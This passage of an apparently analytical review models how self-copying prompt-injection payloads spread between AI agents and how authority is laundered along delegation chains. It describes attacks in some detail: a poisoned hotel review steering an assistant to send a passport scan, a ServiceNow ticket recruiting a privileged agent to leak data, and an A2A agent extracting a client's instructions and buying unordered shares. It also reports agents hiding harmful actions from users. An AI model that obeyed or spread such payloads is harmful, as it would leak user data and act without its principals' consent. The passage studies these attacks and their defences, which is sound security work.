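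The projection assumes the success rate stays the same at every hop, even though AgentWorm's own direct messages became less effective as agents reworded them. If each hop reduced the chance of infection by a tenth, an R₀ of 2 would fall below 1 after seven hops. A payload stored on a web page or in a skill avoids this decline, and some mind virus payloads became more infectious as they spread.

Finally, the model leaves out any collective response. Its operators clean only one infected agent in twenty per cycle even when 95% of agents are infected, although an outbreak that large would probably alarm operators, model developers and marketplaces. Agents can also respond. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that in the mind virus experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a payload in its own instruction file, deleted it and warned the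 agent it was talking to. Cleaning reduces *D* and warnings reduce *p*, but a response helps most if it starts before the infection has spread widely.

### Hubs

Averages can also mislead when some agents have many more contacts than others. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (Jędrzejewski and Mendes, 2026) shows that, in a broad class of mathematical models, two populations with the same average can end up in different states if their members differ in lasting ways, such as in the AI model they run on or the contacts they have.

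*Network* models replace the average number of contacts with a measure of the whole pattern of connections. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives a standard result, according to which an infection dies out if

p × D < 1/λ₁.

Here *p* is the chance of infection per link per cycle, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table of which agents are connected. If every agent has *c* contacts, λ₁ equals *c*, and the rule is the same as before.

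A hub can sustain an infection that the average number of contacts suggests would die out. Suppose a parts supplier's agent exchanges messages with 100 garages that have no contact with each other. The average agent has about two contacts, but λ₁ is √100, or 10. If each link has a 1% chance of passing on the infection per cycle and agents stay infected for 20 cycles, using the average gives an R₀ of 2 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.4, while using λ₁ gives 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2, which is above the threshold. The supplier's agent can infect nearly 20 garages, which can reinfect it after its operator has cleaned it.

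### Feeds with a few widely read posts

A forum can put every agent on it in contact with all the others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), an analysis of AI trading systems, considers a simulated market in which every agent reads every forum post, so each agent's number of contacts is the number of agents minus one. Using injection success rates for current models, the paper calculates that an infection would cross the threshold for taking off once the forum had more than ten agents, even with the most resistant model.

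On a large platform, agents can't read everything. If every agent on each visit reads the 15 newest posts and writes one, the average post has 15 readers, whether the site has a thousand agents or a million. The number of contacts per agent no longer grows with the population. A ranking such as Moltbook's "Hot" list gives some posts far more than 15 readers and leaves most with fewer.

This unevenness makes outbreaks less likely to start but larger when they do. If infections happen at random and every infected agent is equally infectious, an outbreak with an R₀ of 2 that begins with one agent dies out by chance about 20% of the time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found much more uneven spread, within the range reported for Covid-19, in its simulations of 30 assistants running on Kimi-K2.6. With spread that uneven, the chance of dying out would be about 70%. An attacker can compensate by starting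 in several places. All 12 of the paper's large simulations began with three poisoned documents and produced an outbreak, although four of the 36 assistants chosen to receive those documents never adopted the goal.

The three assistants that infected the most others (19, 16 and 12) were each the most widely read in their run. Well-connected assistants spread the attack further but were about as likely as the rest to catch it. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones became infected, compared with 92% of the others. In the smaller simulations, however, measures such as group size and the number of connections did not predict how many assistants became infected. These simulations had at most 12 assistants each, so the particular documents that circulated may have mattered more.

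### Projected and observed spread

*Share-Borne AI Virus* counted infections in a simulation and found early reproduction numbers of 1.3 to 2.1. These numbers are for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, which had the rest of the run, more than 50 steps in all, to infect others. AgentWorm projects that an infected agent would infect at least that many others in a single cycle. A time step and a cycle are different lengths, but the growth also looked different. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the number of infected assistants rose by about one every two steps instead of multiplying, because assistants had to wait for somebody to share an infected document.

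These estimates are rough because each model had only 19 to 30 early infections. The highest, 2.1 for Kimi, would be about 1.4 without the one assistant that infected 19 others. For assistants infected between steps 16 and 30, the estimates fell to between 0.4 and 0.9, mainly because fewer uninfected assistants were left.

As of early October 2026, nobody has documented an attack spreading widely from agent to agent outside a laboratory. Joos reports no outbreak of the self-copying attack on Copilot, and Wu and colleagues say their results do not demonstrate a chain of infections. AgentWorm's projection implies that most of 40,000 Minimax agents would be infected within about four hours of a release if each cycle lasted 30 minutes, like Moltbook's default heartbeat.

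No such outbreak has been found, but that is weak evidence against the projection, because nobody is known to have released AgentWorm or anything as carefully tuned. It does suggest that ordinary attempts fall below the threshold. About 400 authors tried to spread something like a mind virus on Moltbook. If one in a hundred had started a growing outbreak, the archive should contain about four. The search described earlier found no clear case, though it could not rule out hidden spread.

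### What a real estimate would need

Estimating R₀ in a real population requires knowing how many different agents read an infected agent's messages, posts and files, how many of those readers adopt the payload and pass it on, how long agents stay infected, and how often they catch the same payload again. Averages are not enough, because a few widely read agents can determine the outcome. The reproduction number also determines what share of agents operators would have to protect, so an error in any of these quantities would also affect plans for defence. Wu and colleagues say they have not measured the rates of contact and recovery, among other things, and that doing so requires experiments on whole groups of agents with detailed logging.

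*Share-Borne AI Virus* could count infections because its researchers had every log. They traced each infection to the last document the assistant had read that came from an infected assistant or from the attacker. They could check that document for 24 transmissions, and it was infected in 23 of them. In an open ecosystem, a platform may know which agents fetched a post, but only the operators can see whether their agents saved the payload, so neither can calculate R₀ alone.

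## Does a mix of models slow the spread or speed it up?

The driver's assistant, the garage's agent and the parts supplier's agent may each run on a different company's model. This variety might protect everyone, because an agent that rejects a payload ends that branch of the chain. Farmers sometimes sow several varieties of a crop in one field for a similar reason, since a fungus that lands on a resistant plant can't use it to reach the next one. But variety might also help the attacker, because some agents in a large mix will run on weak models, and they can keep a payload circulating until it reaches others like them.

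Both views can be right because they start from different populations. Mixing models slows an infection if it replaces weak agents with resistant ones, and speeds it up if it does the reverse. The effect is harder to predict when a mixed population has the same average resistance as a uniform one, because it depends on how much the models differ, whether a payload that works on one model works on others, and which agents interact.

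### How much models differ

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their action payloads, such as the one that runs an unknown install script, on chains of agents using several models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even an agent that started with the payload in its own instruction file refused to spread it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its instruction file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to its resistance.

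How the models rank in susceptibility also changes with the payload. In the teams of coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the belief in AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4, Haiku and Sonnet did not. The belief about AI welfare spread on all of these models except DeepSeek, which did not write to its memory file. It spread even on Sonnet, which was immune to the action payloads.

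Across five models, AgentWorm's success rate ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. Zhang and colleagues project rapid growth even in a population running entirely on Kimi, so none of the five would do much to stop the worm. A mix of them would give a success rate between Kimi's and Minimax's.

The differences were larger when Manjusha and Emani put one jailbreak into the instruction files of seven open models. They also tried disguising the harmful questions. Replacing spaces with invisible characters did not change the order of the models, and phonetic spelling only swapped the fifth and seventh. But they used the same jailbreak each time, so the order might not hold for a different kind of attack.

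### Attacks that work on several models

A mix of models would slow the spread a great deal if each payload worked on only one model. With ten equally common models, a payload could infect only one in ten of the agents it reached, so its reproduction number would be a tenth of what it would be if every agent ran on the model it infects. An attacker could release ten payloads, one for each model, but each would have the same reduced reproduction number. This protection disappears if one payload works on all ten models.

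The largest test of this comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios by hiding instructions in content such as emails, code or web pages. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and did not reveal this in its final answer to the user. For example, an agent checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

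In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded, including some against every model. The table compares the range of success rates with the ranges in the two other studies.

| Study | What counted as success | Most resistant model | Least resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agent stored, executed and passed on the payload | Kimi-K2.5, 40% | Minimax-M2.5, 84% |
| Manjusha and Emani | Model answered a forbidden question | GLM-5.3-Flash, 13.7% | Gemma 4 26B, 68.9% |
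| Dziemian and colleagues | Agent took a harmful action, usually without revealing it | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |

The percentages are not comparable between studies because the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' failures, while the other studies used finished attacks. But the gap between models within the competition is very wide. Participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

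Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% worked on more vulnerable models. Similarly, the mind-virus action payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved on Haiku usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, which was easier to infect.

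Some attacks needed very little adaptation. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together, they worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios.

The competition's results may overstate how well attacks transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so the attacks were not developed independently. The successful attacks on Opus also came from only about a third of the scenarios. If those scenarios were easier to attack on any model, these attacks would do well on other models even if they were no stronger than the rest.

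Still, the results suggest that a mix of models mainly protects against attacks that take little effort to develop. Resistant agents will probably stop a payload developed on a weak model. But an attacker who searches for a payload that beats the most resistant model may get one that works on much of the population. The search can take a lot of effort, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but the attacker has to do it only once.

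None of the competition's attacks had to copy themselves. To spread between models, a self-copying payload has to capture an agent on one model and make it write something that captures an agent on another. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect beliefs to be harder to preserve in a more varied population, because agents reword what they pass on. If agents share a link to a fixed copy of the payload, rewording matters less, and the payload only has to work on each new model that reads it.

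### Two populations with the same average

Suppose an infected agent contacts three others before its operator cleans it. The chance that a contact leads to a new infection is

infectiousness of the sender × susceptibility of the receiver.

Susceptibility measures how easily an agent takes up a payload, and infectiousness how well it then passes it on. If every agent scores 0.5 on both, the reproduction number is

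3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

so the infection dies out.

Now suppose half of the agents run on a weak model that scores 0.9 on both, and half on a resistant model that scores 0.1 on both. The average scores are still 0.5. But the weak agents are nine times as likely to catch the payload, so they account for 90% of new infections. The average infectiousness of a newly infected agent is therefore

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

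The agents it contacts still have an average susceptibility of 0.5, which gives a reproduction number of

3 × 0.82 × 0.5 = 1.23.

The infection now grows, even though half of the agents have become much harder to infect.

This happens because the agents that catch the payload most easily are also the best at spreading it. In general, if agents meet at random, the reproduction number is

R = contacts × average of (susceptibility × infectiousness).

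If the easily infected agents were poor spreaders instead, variety would slow the infection. If half the agents scored 0.9 for susceptibility and 0.1 for infectiousness, and the other half scored the reverse, R would be only 3 × 0.09 = 0.27.

There is limited evidence on whether models that are easy to infect are also good at infecting others. Sonnet 4.6 scores low on both, since it refuses payloads from other agents and doesn't spread one from its own instruction file. Gemini 3 Flash replaced its instruction file with a payload more readily than Haiku did, and agents that held an action payload in that file were much better at infecting others. But a weak model may be easy to persuade and still be bad at copying text or saving it in the right place. The calculation therefore shows what can happen in a mix of models, but not how much the effect matters for real ones.

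The example also shows that whether a mix slows the spread depends on what it is compared with. If every agent ran on the weak model, R would be 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, and if every agent ran on the resistant model, it would be 0.03. The mix, at 1.23, is halfway between them. Adding resistant agents to a weak population therefore lowers R, which in this example falls below 1 once they make up about 60% of the population. Replacing a population of moderately resistant agents with a half-and-half mix raises R.

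### Easier to start, but sometimes smaller

A mix of models can make an infection more likely to take off but still limit how far it spreads. The table extends the example with the SIS model, in which cleaned agents can be reinfected.

| Contacts before cleaning | Uniform population: R | Uniform population: share infected in the long run | Mixed population: R | Mixed population: share infected in the long run |
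|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0% | 1.23 | 11% |
| 6 | 1.50 | 33% | 2.46 | 37% |
| 12 | 3.00 | 67% | 4.92 | 56% |

With three contacts, the infection persists only in the mixed population. With twelve, it persists in both populations, but fewer agents are infected in the mixed one. About 80% of the weak agents there are infected, so few are left to infect, and only about 31% of the resistant agents are infected.

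Jędrzejewski and Mendes found the same pattern in a model where each agent has a fixed balance between catching an infection and recovering from it. At a low transmission rate, they calculated that the infected share would be about 43% in a population with widely varying agents and 33% in a uniform one with the same average. At twice that rate, the shares were about 60% and 67%. Unlike the agents in the table, theirs also differ in how quickly they recover, so the pattern does not depend on one particular kind of difference.

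For operators, the lower threshold may matter more than the smaller final share of agents infected, because an infection that never takes off needs no clean-up. But if a highly infectious payload is likely to get in, a mix can leave more agents working.

### Which agents meet

These calculations assume that agents meet at random, but agents on the same model may meet each other more often. A firm may choose one model for all its agents, and one person's accounts on Moltbook may all run on the same model. The table shows how this clustering changes the reproduction number in the example with three contacts.

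| Share of contacts with agents on the same model | R |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 50%, as in random mixing | 1.23 |
| 75% | 1.83 |
| 100% | 2.43 |

All four populations contain the same agents. The infection dies out when weak agents mostly meet resistant ones, but if weak agents mostly meet each other, it grows almost as fast as it would without the resistant agents. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing which agents exchange messages as well as how many run on each model.

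Clustering can also contain the damage. If agents on the two models never interact, a payload that starts among agents on the more vulnerable model can't reach the others. In practice, a payload might spread quickly among one firm's agents and occasionally cross to another firm through a request to a supplier.

The model behind a hub can matter more than the overall mix. In the earlier example of a parts supplier whose agent exchanges messages with 100 garages, the reproduction number was 2 once the hub was taken into account. If the supplier switched to a model one-tenth as susceptible and one-tenth as infectious, the number would fall to 0.2, even if all 100 garages kept their old models. Switching all the garages instead of the supplier would have the same effect, but would take 100 decisions rather than one.

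### Mixed populations in experiments

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a mixed population directly, though mainly to evaluate a defence. The agents chat in random pairs about images from their albums. The attack is an image altered slightly so that agents choose it more often and respond to it with harmful text. An agent that receives the image stores it and may later show it to others.

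In the main experiments, every agent used the same model, LLaVA-1.5, which the researchers note makes the population more vulnerable. In another run, they gave each agent either LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP at random, along with one of two encoders, the programs that select an image from the album. They report that the attack performed worse in this mixed population.

This is weak evidence that variety slows the spread. The paper presents the result as a graph, without a success rate for each model. If InstructBLIP or the second encoder was harder to attack, a population that used only that model or encoder might have done better still. Four agents were also spreading a cure during the run, so the graph does not show what the attack would have done on its own. Variety may also offer less protection against text, because any language model can read a written instruction, whereas an attacker calculates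 the changes to an image against particular models and encoders.

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) also compared a uniform group with a mixed one, but studied the spread of preferences instead of attacks. Three agents judged each other's answers, and each gradually shifted towards the style of reasoning its judges favoured, such as working step by step. Liu's measure of how strongly preferences reinforced each other was 1.40 for three DeepSeek agents and 1.30 for a mix of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude.

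The difference is too small to show much. Another measurement of three DeepSeek agents with different judging instructions also gave 1.30, and one with neutral instructions gave 1.50. The measure is above 1 whenever the agents influence each other, so a value above 1 does not mean that a preference will take over. The more useful finding is that preferences spread most when the agents had neutral instructions. Liu attributes this to tendencies the agents share because they run on the same model, but the finding rests on very few runs with three agents.

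### Different models with shared parts

Agents that run on different models can still share the same weakness. AgentWorm, for example, relies on the way OpenClaw loads an agent's instruction file, which is the same for every model. This helps explain why the attack worked on all five models. Zhang and colleagues also looked at public OpenClaw configurations and found none that had switched on the controls that would break the infection cycle, and changing the model does not change those settings.

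A different harness helps only if it lacks the feature the attack relies on. The rewritten version of AgentWorm still worked on Hermes because Hermes also lets agents change files that affect their later behaviour.

Skill marketplaces are another hidden source of uniformity. If the driver's assistant and the garage's agent install the same malicious skill, the payload only has to work on each model separately, without being passed intact from one to the other in conversation. The jailbreak that Manjusha and Emani tested worked, to varying degrees, on models from seven developers.

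Models can also share weaknesses because of how developers train them. In the competition, text that imitated a model's own reasoning was among the most successful methods against models from OpenAI and Anthropic and against the open models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks that worked across many models exploit something common to how developers train models to follow instructions.

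Models from the same developer may be especially likely to share weaknesses. Apart from attacks that had beaten Opus itself, only those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also an Anthropic model, succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was also one of the most resistant models, so attacks strong enough to beat it might have done relatively well against Opus even without a shared weakness.

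Papadopoulos and colleagues studied two models from different developers, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-32B. They compared each model's internal activity under payloads that used the themes of resonance and consciousness with its activity under plain versions of the same payloads. In both models, the difference resembled the activity linked to personas such as "oracle" and "echo". When the researchers added this difference artificially, both models contacted other agents more often. The themed payloads may also have urged agents more strongly to spread the message, which could explain part of the effect. If the link is real, the same wording could encourage spread among models from different developers.

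An operator who wants useful variety therefore has to consider more than which model each agent runs on. Agents on different models can still share a harness, default settings and skills. Even among agents on the same model, some may be able to edit their own instructions and others not, and for a payload that depends on such edits, this may matter more than a difference in model.

### The comparison that is missing

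None of these results directly compares how the same payload spreads over many hops in uniform and mixed populations that are otherwise matched. Researchers could test this with the virus chains from *Mind Viruses*, by running one chain per model in which every agent uses that model, and others in which each new agent gets a model at random. All the chains would need the same harness, instructions and number of meetings.

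Experiments would also have to measure susceptibility separately from infectiousness. Two models give four combinations of sender and receiver, including each model paired with a copy of itself. With ten models, there are 100 combinations, and testing each one 50 times would take 5,000 meetings. The results would show whether multiplying the sender's infectiousness by the receiver's susceptibility predicts the infection rate. It might not if, for example, a model is unusually receptive to text reworded by another copy of itself.

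The choice of payload could determine the result. A payload tuned to one model would make the mixed population look safer, while one tuned to all the models would remove much of that advantage. A fair test would include both, allow the same budget for finding each, and report how much of that budget each search needed. It would also run long enough to measure the final share of infected agents as well as early growth, since a mix of models can raise one and lower the other.

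## How does authority pass along a chain of agents with different operators?

Whether an agent accepts a payload depends on its model and on where the message seems to come from. The driver's assistant might ignore a demand from a stranger but act on the same demand from the garage, because the driver chose the garage. If the garage's agent was only relaying a demand from the parts supplier's agent, the assistant has acted on the word of a supplier the driver has never heard of. This is *transitive trust*: A trusts B and B trusts C, so A acts on C's word, although nobody decided that A should trust C.

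The risk grows with the number of operators. If each of *n* operators has an independent 5% chance of passing on an attacker's text, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

or 14% for three operators and 40% for ten.

A *delegation chain* is a sequence of agents in which each passes a task, and some authority, to the next. Answers return along the same chain. An attacker with no authority over the first agent can try to place text where the last agent will read it and rely on the trusted agents in between to pass it back. *Authority laundering* occurs when a request from an untrusted source gains the authority of a trusted agent that relays it.

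### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

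The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. Tymshare first let programs switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. Customers would have no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't give the compiler one.

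*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the software security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents too. Capabilities would limit what an agent can reach, but an agent is harder to protect than a compiler. The compiler's code determined which authority went with which output, whereas a model decides how to use its authority after reading text from strangers. An attacker may therefore persuade the model to use a valid capability for the wrong purpose.

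### A poisoned review

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to find a quiet hotel room for up to €600. The assistant passes the task to a travel company's booking agent, with permission to charge that amount, and the booking agent asks a hotel's agent which rooms are quiet. The hotel's agent searches the guest reviews, where an attacker has posted a claim that the hotel cancels bookings unless guests send a passport scan to a certain address. The table shows the claim's path back to the traveller.

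| Step | What the receiver can authenticate | What the sender has authority to do | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review to hotel's agent | At most, which account posted the review | Give an opinion of the hotel | Nothing yet, if the agent keeps the text marked as a review |
| Hotel's agent to booking agent | The message came from the hotel's agent | State the hotel's prices and conditions | The claim came from a reviewer and not from the hotel |
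| Booking agent to traveller's assistant | The message came from the booking agent | Offer a room within the traveller's budget | The booking agent never checked the claim |
| Assistant to the attacker's address | The scan came from the traveller's account | Read the traveller's files and send messages | The traveller asked for a room and never agreed to share a passport |

Authentication checks who sent a message, and authorisation decides what that sender may do. In this example, every authentication check succeeds, and each agent sends a kind of message it is entitled to send. But a claim that anyone could have posted now looks like a booking condition from the travel company. The assistant is the confused deputy because it combines the traveller's authority over the files with an address the attacker chose.

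To show what the checks leave out, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow five questions from a theory of privacy: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions the transfer is allowed. Authentication establishes only who sent the information, and only for the most recent sender. They found that when one message contained several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases. The booking agent's reply is such a message, since it combines an offer the traveller wanted with a demand for a passport.

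### What signatures and tokens prove

In A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, an operator can sign its agent card. According to Unit 42, signed cards stop one agent from impersonating another, but they do not stop an attacker from subverting an agent that others trust. The booking agent can therefore verify that it is talking to the hotel's agent, but not that the hotel's staff would approve the message.

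Researchers at the security company LevelBlue point out that an agent looking for help may choose a partner based only on the claims in its card, so a dishonest agent can win tasks by exaggerating its abilities. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a more direct attack, in which a prompt injection in the card's text gets an agent to send user data to an attacker. A signature would identify the card's publisher but wouldn't make the text safe for an agent to read.

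Operators can send permission separately, in a token. OAuth, a common web standard, lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. A 2020 extension, RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, adapts this to delegation. A service can trade one token for another that names both the user and the agent now acting for them, and the new token can also list the agents that acted earlier. But RFC 8693 bars the recipient from using the earlier agents in access decisions. A payment service could record that a charge began with the traveller's assistant and came through the booking agent, but under the standard it could not reject the charge on the grounds that it distrusts an earlier agent in the list.

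Changing this rule would not catch the poisoned review. The tokens show who received authority as it passed down the chain, but the false claim came back up in an ordinary reply. The attacker who wrote the review never held a token, so they would not appear even in a complete list of agents.

### Laundering on working systems

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated authority laundering on ServiceNow, a platform that firms use for internal support requests. He created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he submitted a ticket asking any agent that read it to copy a confidential ticket's text into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, that agent recruited a second one with broader powers. The second agent copied the confidential text, and the low-privileged user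 could then read it.

ServiceNow's access rules worked as designed. By default, its agents run with the rights of the person who starts the task, and the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. The attack closely resembles Hardy's incident, with the administrator's authority in place of the compiler's licence and the ticket's text in place of the file name. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to send data out by email.

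ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Agents published to the same channel join the same team by default and can find each other. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello calls the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Costello gives no success rate. AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring such agents. All the agents belonged to one organisation, which could have changed their settings.

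In late 2025, Unit 42 tested an attack by a hired agent on its client. A financial assistant asked a malicious research assistant for market news over A2A. Before answering, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and its user's earlier conversation. In a second test, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. The user still received the news in both tests.

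In Unit 42's tests, authority was supposed to pass from the client to the agent it gave a task to, but that agent ended up directing the client. A2A lets both sides keep exchanging messages while a task is open, and an ordinary chat window would show the user only the final answer. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A and expects the same problem in any protocol that keeps earlier messages. It had not seen the attack outside its own tests, and those tests do not show how often it would work.

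Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four kinds of attack that travel in messages between agents, using a pipeline of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 50 payloads for each kind. Between 26% and 36% of the payloads got an agent to act outside its role, for an average of 31%. They ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024, and reported only the highest rate, so the 31% is closer to a worst case for older models than to an estimate for current ones. The six agents were also part of one system, so the results may not apply to agents with different operators.

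### Do models obey agents more readily than people?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The researchers gave 18 models from mid-2025 command-line access to a computer and tried to get them to install malware through a message from the user, hidden text in a document, and a request from another agent.

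Each model faced six versions of the attack, with up to three attempts per version, and counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The last two columns of the table give a finer comparison, based on the paper's detailed results.

| Source of the request | Models that installed the malware at least once | Pairings of model and version that worked | Versions that worked on Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
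| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% | 2 of 6 |
| Document | 15 of 18 | about 58% | 1 of 6 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | just over 80% | 5 of 6 |

Overall, models installed the malware only somewhat more often for another agent than for a user, because many installed it whoever asked. The difference was much larger for some of the models that resisted users. Llama 4 refused all six versions of the attack when they came from a user or a document, but carried out four when they came from another agent.

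Lupinacci and colleagues argue that their design isolates the effect of trust between agents, but the tests differed in more than the sender. The user's message and the document both added pressure to run the command at once or to ignore prior knowledge. The second agent received only the command, so it saw fewer signs of an attack. Its instructions also told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The models may have obeyed because this was their assigned job, and they might also have obeyed a user who had the same role and used the same plain wording. The result still matters for delegation chains, since a relay can remove the suspicious wording that would have made the next agent refuse.

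One of their smaller tests had the opposite result. Three models had only a tool for checking network connections. Attacks from users and documents still got them to run malicious commands through it, but a request from another agent did not. The agent that received the request picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused requests more often when the sender claimed to be an AI agent. It tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and on control requests that models often refuse for other reasons. The odds of refusal were 1.43 times as high for the control requests when the sender claimed to be an agent, and 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for those about power. A model that refused 20% of requests from people would, at these ratios, refuse 26% to 36% of those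 from agents. The models only gave advice in a single reply, without tools and with their reasoning switched off.

Status may explain part of the difference between these findings. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) assigned ranks to the agents in each pair and had one ask the other for something it should refuse. Agents complied more often when the request came from a superior. An agent whose instructions say it works for other agents may treat them as superiors too, whereas Martorell and colleagues' models met a stranger that only claimed to be an agent. Agents in the mind virus experiments also became more suspicious after reading that they would meet new agents. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to keep the command, role and tools the same and change only whether the sender is a person or an agent.

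### Permissions that can only shrink

An operator can protect itself by limiting what its agent can do, even if it doesn't know whom the agent's model trusts. In a chain with shrinking permissions, no agent can pass on more authority than it received. The traveller's assistant can reach a payment card, a mailbox and a folder of documents, but it gives the booking agent only the right to spend €600 on a hotel room. The booking agent can narrow this right to one hotel and an exact price before passing it on, but cannot add to it.

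Paul and Nandy enforced fixed limits on each agent's tools outside the model. In their tests, no agent managed to call a tool its role did not allow, but attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time because a hijacked agent could misuse the powers it had. Operators also have to know what each tool can do. When Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the network tool with a program that had an option for running other commands, requests from another agent worked on all three models again.

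The drawback is that somebody has to predict what a task will need. If a local tax brings the hotel bill to €612, the booking agent has to stop and ask for more. The traveller can avoid this by setting a higher limit at the start, but that increases the possible loss.

If the booking agent drops the limit and uses the travel company's own account to deal with the hotel, a malicious request from the hotel's agent can exploit anything that account is allowed to do. The traveller can still lose no more than €600 from the card, so a careless operator mainly exposes itself and those who rely on its account. The card's limit does not protect the passport scan, which the assistant can already access without permission from anyone else in the chain. To protect the scan, the traveller has to block the assistant's access to the document folder while it books the room.

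### A signed record of the request

The traveller could also sign a short statement of the task, such as one quiet room for three nights for at most €600. If the statement is sent along with the request, every agent can compare what it receives with what the traveller wanted, and the signature reveals any change to the statement. Unit 42 recommends a related check but reports no test of how well it works. In this check, the client's software stores the original task and ends the conversation if the other agent strays too far from it.

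A fixed rule can check a price limit, but it can't determine whether a hotel booking calls for a passport scan, since some hotels do ask for identification. A model would have to judge, and the attacker can write the review to influence that judgement. People also describe tasks loosely, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their task when they had no earlier dealings to show what the user had meant to allow. Describing the task more precisely helps, but it gives other operators more information about the traveller. For example, a hotel that sees the €600 limit has less reason to offer a room for €450.

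If the booking agent leaves out the signed statement, the hotel's agent has nothing to check. It can either refuse the booking, which also turns away honest customers of companies that don't use signed statements, or continue without the protection. The traveller's assistant can still compare the final reply with its own copy.

### Labels that stay with the text

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from. If the claim about passports still carried the label "guest review" when it reached the traveller's harness, the harness could block any attempt to send a file because of that claim. Such a rule directly addresses the confused deputy problem. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates freedom from confused deputy attacks to *information flow integrity*, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence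 something that should be protected from it.

Labels are hard to preserve because models rewrite what they read. If the hotel's agent combines its price list with ten reviews in one paragraph, the cautious choice is to give the whole paragraph the label of its least trusted source. After passing through a few agents, nearly every message would have the lowest-trust label, and a strict rule would block ordinary bookings. A looser rule requires deciding which sentence came from which source, and a model can get this wrong.

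Paul and Nandy signed every message in their pipeline and attached a record of where it came from and which agents had contributed to it. This added only three milliseconds per message, and they report that attacks through messages fell from 31% to 2.8%. The size of this drop is hard to explain. They argue that injected instructions cannot forge a signature, but in one of their attacks a compromised agent puts the instructions in its own output. That agent has a valid key, and they do not explain what stops it from signing that output.

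They also credit signing with preventing only three of the four kinds of attack. In the fourth, an agent sends so much text that the receiver's original instructions no longer fit in its input, and this worked 28% of the time without the defence. If signing had no effect on it, the average for all four would be at least 7%, not the reported 2.8%. Signing probably helps against outsiders who insert messages, but the 2.8% is weak evidence that it stops laundering by an agent with its own key.

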